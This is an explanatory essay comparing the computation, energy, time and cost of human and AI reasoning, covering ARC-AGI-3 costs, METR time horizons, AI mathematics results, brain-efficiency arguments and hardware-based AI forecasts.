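The estimate of 2,100 joules leaves out the data centre's cooling and the server's idle time. If cooling and losses in the power supply added 20%, the answer would use about 2,600 joules. Idle time could add more, because a server waiting for requests still draws power. Answering one question alone would also take more energy, since the server is efficient only when it processes many requests together.

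The brain also depends on the rest of the body. Keeping the whole person alive for ten minutes takes about 60,000 joules, five times what the brain uses. If we count the energy used to cool a data centre, there is a good case for counting the energy used by the heart and lungs as well.

A larger model would use more energy, though perhaps not in proportion to its active parameters. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about a quarter of Qwen's active parameters but processed only about twice as many tokens per second on the same server. If energy rose in proportion, the model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 37,000 joules for 20,000 tokens, which is three times the brain's total but less than the whole body's.

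### Elapsed time

Elapsed time is the easiest measure to compare, because a clock can time both people and machines. If a model writes 100 tokens a second for one user, 6,800 tokens take 68 seconds and 20,000 take 200 seconds. The server in the Lenovo researchers' test reached 44,400 tokens a second only by working on many answers at once. It could not finish one answer in a fraction of a second, because the model has to write each token before it can start the next.

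For the same reason, extra attempts need not take extra time. A hundred attempts use a hundred times as much computation and energy as one, but with enough hardware they can all run at once and still finish in 200 seconds. A hundred people could also work on the problem in parallel, doing a total of nearly 17 hours of work in ten minutes.

### Money, mistakes and waiting

Qwen's answer costs 2.5 cents at $3.60 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November prices for two newer OpenAI models. A 20,000-token answer would cost 80 cents from GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, and 20 cents from the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million. Ten minutes of a person's time costs $5 at $30 an hour, or $25 at $150 an hour.

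The models are much cheaper than the person for one attempt, but 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $80, more than the person would cost even at the higher wage.

Prices are a poor guide to computation. Wani and colleagues, who work for the server manufacturer Lenovo, calculated that running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on an owned server would cost 14 cents per million tokens, about one twenty-sixth of the cloud price. Their figure covers hardware, power, cooling and maintenance over five years, but assumes that the owner has enough work to keep the server busy. An older model, Qwen3-32B, uses nearly twice as many active parameters per token, yet its cloud price was about a seventh of the newer model's. Wages are a poor guide too, because a specialist may charge five times as much as a student without using five times as many synaptic events.

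The cost of getting a wrong answer may matter more than the price of the attempt. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add the two together, along with the cost of waiting:

> total cost = price of the answer + (cost per minute of waiting × minutes) + (cost of a mistake × chance of a mistake)

Suppose a person charges $25 and makes a mistake 5% of the time, while a model charges 80 cents and makes one 8% of the time. If a mistake costs $10, the expected cost is $25.50 for the person and $1.60 for the model, ignoring the cost of waiting. If a mistake costs $1,000, the expected cost is $75 for the person and about $81 for the model. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how a small difference in accuracy can outweigh a large difference in price when mistakes are expensive.

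Zellinger and Thomson used this method to compare six models on difficult questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. When waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. They also estimated from malpractice payouts that a mistake in medical diagnosis costs $333, which is high enough that the cost of running a model hardly matters.

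### What ARC Prize pays people and models

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC puzzles, publishes enough detail to compare the monetary cost of people and models on the same tasks. People can solve the puzzles without special knowledge. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on a task from the first edition of the puzzles and 300 seconds on one from the second.

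The third edition, released in March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with small games called environments. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Each environment has several levels and is designed so that people can finish it in about 20 minutes, though most take only a few minutes.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran it on the 55 environments that it keeps for testing commercial models. Dividing the bill by 55 gives the cost per environment:

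| Set-up and reasoning effort | Score | Total cost | Cost per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 |
| Standard, maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| Provider adapter, high | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Provider adapter, maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |

In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, so it can build on earlier work. Greater effort made the standard runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves to finish. The cost per task therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and the same model can cost more than twice as much in one set-up as in another.

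The foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco for its human tests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts their pay at about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public environments. If each attempt took 20 minutes, it would use about $29 of the session fee. Dividing this by the success rate and adding the $5 bonus gives about $73 per solved environment.

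On these figures, GPT-6 Astra's $342 is nearly five times the human cost. The comparison is rough because the model played private environments, which are harder than the public ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a closer match, Tycho, a system that scored 100% on the public environments in July for $2,986, or $119 per environment. But anyone can study the public environments before building a system to play them, whereas the human players had never seen them.

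The human figure also depends on how long attempts take and what we count as the cost. It would fall to about $39 if attempts took ten minutes instead of 20. The session fee also pays people to travel to a testing centre, so it is probably more than the work itself would cost. Data Phoenix reports that the foundation put the human cost for the second edition at $17 per task, based on what it had paid, but believed $2 to $5 was closer to the real cost. Those tasks take about five minutes each, so $17 per task is $204 an hour, and $2 to $5 is $24 to $60 an hour.

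A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a model used little computation. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical successful person:

> level score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level scores 25% on that level. The credit for taking fewer actions than the person is capped. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so a model could write a million tokens before every move without lowering its score.

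We can't work out the computation from the bill either, because OpenAI does not publish how many active parameters the model has, and the bill combines different kinds of token. Based on the price changes Artificial Analysis reports, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for input it had already processed and $50 for output. The same $342 could pay for very different amounts of text.

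Newer models have since scored higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

### Task lengths in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its main measure of a model's ability is the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour. The model might finish such a task in five minutes, or work on it for much longer than the expert.

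Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then tested models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. METR published its latest results in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models still do less well than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

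The human times in this measure are less reliable for long tasks. METR's January version (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the other 26. Measurement has become more difficult since then, according to the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

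For short tasks, human time is also a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He estimated from the data how difficulty changes with the logarithm of human time, whereas METR had assumed a steady rise. The estimated curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than improving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

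The ten-minute problem is in the middle of the flat part. If mathematics follows the same pattern as software, a problem that takes people 20 minutes may be barely harder for a model than one that takes them ten. But our estimate of the person's computation would double, because it is proportional to time. Fithian measured whether models succeeded, not how many tokens they used, so we can't tell from his results whether the model's computation would also rise.

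METR has also compared the cost of people and models on one research task, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR considers this estimate very uncertain.

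METR then let six AI models work on the task separately, each with a budget of up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so further gains were probably harder to find than the average gain in the human record. The human estimate includes failed work, which took up most of the contributors' time. Counting only the ten minutes a person spends on a successful solution would leave out time spent on failed attempts.

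### Rewriting large programs

In 2026, GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing 800,000 lines of Rust code (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, did most of the work using AI agents, with support from a team. The work took about 14.5 weeks and people reviewed the code, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

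*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports an AI bill of around $120,000, plus about three weeks of Toub's time. At $150 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would add $18,000, for a total of $138,000. Toub estimated that, before AI agents, the job would have taken a whole team a year or two. A team of six, each working 2,000 hours a year at the same rate, would have cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, or 13 to 26 times as much.

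The size of the team and the hourly rate are assumptions, and nobody did the rewrite by hand for comparison. The $138,000 also leaves out the time other people spent reviewing the code. Even so, the conclusion that AI was cheaper does not depend on the exact numbers. At $150 an hour, $138,000 would pay for 920 hours, or one engineer for about 23 weeks, and one person probably could not write 800,000 lines of working code in that time. The advantage may be smaller on other kinds of work. Engineer's Codex points out that rewriting suits AI agents because the old program shows what the new one should do.

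The same was true of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developers used dozens of agents to convert about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. They had written Bun's tests in a different language from the program, so they could use the same tests to check the new version. This let agents do much of the early work automatically (Willison, 2026).

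## Which arguments depend on the human figure

We can tell that AI made the GitHub rewrite cheaper without knowing how much computation a programmer's brain does. Other claims about human and machine reasoning are harder to judge, because people often make them without naming a unit. A claim about operations requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 or more, but a claim about energy, money or the number of attempts may not require one.

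### Brute force

People often say that machines solve problems by brute force and humans do not. This could mean that machines do more operations or that they try more alternatives. Deep Blue tried more alternatives than Kasparov, but it may not have done more operations.

Language models try far fewer alternatives than Deep Blue did. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. An unreleased version of Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. An employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they greatly improved a related result. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. The rest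 checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

The whole effort took 31 million output tokens, so the 650 failed ideas used an average of fewer than 48,000 tokens each. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, but if it had 100 billion active parameters, 48,000 tokens would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly the earlier estimate for each position a chess player considers. The match is a coincidence that depends on assumed numbers, but the example shows that a system can do a great deal of computation while considering only a few hundred alternatives.

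We would need a record of mathematicians' failed attempts to find out whether Claude tried more ideas than people had, and mathematicians rarely publish those. A better estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would not help. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that working with AI involves "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks", but people also did that before AI.

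The claim about total operations does need the brain's FLOP/s, which is too uncertain to support the claim even when the machine effort is very large. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had around 10,000 agents and that the solution took about 130 billion output tokens. With 100 billion active parameters, again an assumption, generating those tokens took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the computation for text the agents read.

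A brain running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would match the agents' computation in three days, but one running at 10¹³ FLOP/s would take 82 years. People had also worked on the problem for about 90 years. If that work totaled 100 person-years of 2,000 hours each, the mathematicians did 28 times as much computation as the agents, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, or about a quarter as much, assuming 10¹³.

### The brain's efficiency

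People who call the brain far more efficient than a computer may mean that it uses less energy per answer, or that it does more computation with each joule. The two are related:

> joules per answer = FLOP per answer ÷ FLOP per joule

For the ten-minute problem, with the whole brain counted at 20 watts, this gives:

| System | FLOP per joule | FLOP per answer | Joules per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
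| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 12,000 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 12,000 |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 12,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a busy server | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2,100 |

Raising the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s raises its computation per joule and its computation per answer by the same factor, so its energy per answer doesn't change. The energy comparison therefore doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s. It still depends on whether we count all of the brain's energy or only the rise above rest.

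The brain does more computation per joule than the server throughout Carlsmith's main range, by a factor of about 5 to 50,000. *Brain efficiency* gives a factor of 30 by assuming that a brain using 10 watts does about as many operations per second as a graphics chip using 300 watts. So this version of the claim is probably true, though nobody knows how large the brain's advantage is. The claim would be false if 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s were enough to match the brain, which some of the arguments for a lower figure allow.

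### An energy argument against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, use the brain's efficiency to argue that AI far beyond human ability is out of reach with present-day chips. They start with a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. It used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same slow speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. After a correction for the slowness, they conclude that a brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer. They then calculate the power a superintelligence would need:

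> power = power of one brain × relative efficiency × number of brains × margin of superiority

Assuming 12 watts per brain, 8 billion brains and a margin of three, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. Even to surpass only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan's figure for relative efficiency is about four times too high on their own data. They put one second of simulated human thought at 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, and a brain uses 12 joules in that time, so the ratio is 6.4 × 10¹². Correcting this lowers the power for the one-person version to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts. They also allow that a machine that copied the brain's function without the biological detail might be 1,000 times more efficient, which would lower the power to 2.3 × 10¹¹ watts, about a fifth of American generating capacity. This is still a huge amount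 of power, but it does not support their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement far above what a large country can generate.

The more serious problem is their premise that a machine must do "the same amount of computation" as the brain, and that a detailed simulation shows how much that is. As with Carlsmith's microchip example, the computation needed to simulate every part of a system is a poor guide to the computation needed to do its job another way. Scaled up to a whole human brain in real time, the Blue Brain simulation would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. That is more than 60 times the number of bits a 20-watt brain could erase per second at the Landauer limit, so the simulation probably does a lot of arithmetic that the brain's work does not require.

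Machines have also done difficult work on much less power. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used energy at the rate estimated earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, they averaged about 760 kilowatts over the 88 hours. Even if the true figure were 1,000 times higher, it would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the power Stiefel and Coggan say a machine would need to surpass one person.

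They would not accept this as a counterexample, because they exclude success in limited domains and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including the ability to act and adapt. A machine could prove theorems without meeting that standard. But if mathematics takes so much less power than their method implies, we have little reason to trust the method for other abilities. Unlike the comparison of joules per answer, their argument depends on how much computation the brain does, and that figure is too uncertain to support it.

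### Equal resources in a contest

People and machines had the same time limit at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal.

Neither company said how much computation its system used. Google's system explored many possible solutions at once, and the company also gave it high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach the contest (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's researchers told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that they had scaled up parallel computation, but would not go into detail (*OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving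 Elite-Level Math*). They had used a lot of computation on the sixth problem, but the model's output was that it had no answer.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best. Students would probably score higher if several could work separately and submit only the best attempt. She also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said that the organisation could not validate how much computation the models used.

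Tao made a broader version of this point. He asked what would happen to the students' scores if their team leader gave them several days per problem, let them work together, steered them away from dead ends, or silently withdrew the team when nobody found a solution. He also imagined a machine that speeds up time, giving students months to work during a four-and-a-half-hour session. Running thousands of copies of a model is a little like this, except that the copies have to share what they learn.

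*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post about the results, replies that parallel work is fair because AI can use it in the real world, just as many of a person's neurons can fire at once. It adds that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao lists. These are good replies if we want to know what AI can do, but they don't help us judge whether a model reasons better than a student with the same resources.

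To give both sides the same amount of computation, the organisers would have to know how much a student's brain does. Over nine hours, Carlsmith's range gives 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the limit could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 million to 16 billion tokens, which is too wide a range to base a rule on. A limit on energy would be easier to set because it doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s. A student's brain uses about 650,000 joules in nine hours, enough for the same model to write roughly 350,000 tokens. A limit in dollars would also avoid the need for a FLOP/s estimate. The organisers could enforce either limit if the companies let someone inspect their logs.

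### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

The companies have since said more about the resources behind their mathematical results, though not consistently.

| Result | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| Gold-medal scores at the IMO, July 2025 | Time limit only |
| OpenAI's solutions to ten open problems, 2026 | Tokens worth about $2,000 in total |
| Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | 31 million output tokens |
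| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, September 2026 | 130 billion output tokens, 88 hours, about 10,000 agents |
| The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No figure for computation |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost of $2,000, or about $200 per problem, but this covers only the tokens needed to find those ten solutions. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, in a comment quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Leaving out the failed attempts makes the average cost of a solution look lower than it was.

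In September, OpenAI was more open about failed attempts. Its agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they tried, and less than half of these, 130 billion, went towards the Navier–Stokes solution. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The FLOPs and energy can't be worked out from these figures because OpenAI has not said how large the model is.

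Outsiders have had to guess how much computation went into proving the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the blogger behind Grey Enlightenment guessed that the work took at least 1,000 times as much computation as the blogger's own AI-assisted project, but believed that the written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later said this number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. The length of a finished proof is a poor guide to how much computation went into finding it anyway.

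### Scoring intelligence by efficiency

Some researchers would build the use of resources into the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued that skill at a task is a bad measure because a developer can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is:

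> intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet defined these quantities in terms of information, using the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a given result. No general method can calculate that length exactly, so the formula is more useful as a guide for designing tests than for scoring test-takers. He left out computation, time and energy, but said a later definition might include them.

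People do very well on the experience part of this standard. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which is more than 30,000 times as much text. The comparison leaves out everything the person saw and touched, and any knowledge evolution built into the brain. Allowing generously for these might reduce people's advantage a lot, but it would not involve FLOPs.

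Later editions of the puzzles measure efficiency in other ways. In 2025, ARC Prize began reporting cost per task alongside scores, and ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. Neither measure requires an estimate of the brain's computation. A test that scored people and models by FLOPs per correct answer would need one, and a person's score could vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on the estimate used.

### Forecasts from hardware

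Forecasters have long used the brain's capacity to estimate when AI will reach human level. Moravec, who based his estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second on the retina, predicted in 1997 that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough, and that a $1,000 computer would reach this around 2020. He expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029.

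Moravec was about right on the hardware. Nvidia's V100 chip reached his figure in 2017, and consumer graphics cards did so a few years later. Kurzweil's forecast overestimated hardware performance by a factor of about 100. But the V100 did not bring human-level AI in 2017, because nobody had yet trained a model that could use it that well, and enough computation to run a brain-like system may not be enough to train one.

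In a 2020 report known as *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra used the brain's capacity and several other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* reports that her best guess was 2050, with a conservative estimate of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040. She gave an 18% chance of such a system by 2036.

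Those dates now look too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this more to Cotra's assumptions about growth than to her use of the brain. Her approach implied that the effective computation available for training, which includes improvements in algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 update of the model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

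A simple calculation shows why the brain's capacity matters less here than in other arguments. Suppose human-level AI needs 10¹² times as much effective computation as the best model of 2020, and that an error of 100 in the brain's FLOP/s changes this by the same factor. With constant growth, the dates are:

| Increase needed since 2020 | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
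|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10¹² | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2045 | 2034 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 moves the forecast date by two to four years, while changing the assumed growth rate moves it by about ten. If a larger model also needed proportionally more training data, an error in the capacity estimate would affect both model size and the amount of data, and would move the date by four to seven years. So uncertainty about the brain's capacity makes this kind of forecast less precise, but not useless.

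A more basic objection is that the brain may be the wrong guide to how much computation AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who criticised the report when it came out, did not trust the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such change has happened and that AI has mostly improved through more computation and better algorithms. It also says that Cotra's estimate of the computation needed may have been close by luck, and a single forecast is too little evidence to tell luck from a sound method.

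### Charging training to an answer

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time. He thought AI had probably already caught up with people in energy per answer once both were trained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*).

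Altman is right that the comparison should treat both sides alike, and his claim about catching up is plausible. He said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules, which is about as much as the brain uses in a minute. By that figure, ChatGPT would use less energy on any question that takes a person longer than a minute, if we count all the energy the brain uses. But the figure is older than OpenAI's current models, and a hard mathematics problem takes more energy than an average query.

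The energy for a human upbringing is easy to estimate:

> 20 watts × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours

The 3,500 kilowatt-hours covers only the brain. Altman's "all of the food" would come to about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, assuming an adult's 100 watts for all 20 years. If the person then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, they have time for 480,000 ten-minute problems. Each problem's share of that brain energy is about 26,000 joules, and adding the 12,000 joules used on the problem itself gives about 38,000.

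For a model, we can use the earlier comparison in which training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took as much computation as about 13 billion answers of 10,000 tokens. At the 0.32 joules per token estimated for Qwen, which has a similar number of active parameters, an answer takes 3,200 joules and the training about 12 million kilowatt-hours. That is as much as the brains of some 3,400 people use in their first 20 years. The share that belongs to each answer depends on how many answers the model gives:

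| Answers over the model's lifetime | Training energy per answer | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 43,000,000 J | 43,000,000 J |
| 1 billion | 43,000 J | 46,000 J |
| 10 billion | 4,300 J | 7,500 J |
| 100 billion | 430 J | 3,600 J |

The model overtakes the person at about 1.2 billion answers. A popular model could reach that number, but one replaced after a few weeks might not. The estimate for the model leaves out failed training runs, later rounds of training and chip manufacturing, while the estimate for the person leaves out parents and teachers. All of these are hard to measure, but none depends on how many FLOPs a brain performs.

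Whether to count training depends on the decision. If someone has a problem to solve today, the energy used to raise the person and train the model is already gone, so neither should count. A company deciding whether to train a new model should count the training energy, because it can still choose not to train the model. It should not subtract the food energy of a person's 20-year upbringing from that figure, since people would raise children anyway.

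### Whether to include evolution

Altman also included the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, whose struggle to survive and understand the world helped produce people today. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remarks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

Any number we put on this is almost arbitrary. If 100 billion brains each used 20 watts for an average of 30 years, they used about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilowatt-hours. Divided among the 8 billion people alive now, that is 66,000 kilowatt-hours each, or about 500,000 joules for each of a person's 480,000 problems. Each share would be smaller if we included future generations and larger if we went back beyond the first modern humans, and there is no clear place to stop.

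Evolution is more clearly relevant in Cotra's report, which estimates the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolutionary history as a guide to how much searching it might take to find a design as capable as a human being. That search happened once, and its size matters if AI developers have to repeat it. Counting it toward a person's answer but not a model's would be inconsistent, because the model learned from text written by people, who also evolved.
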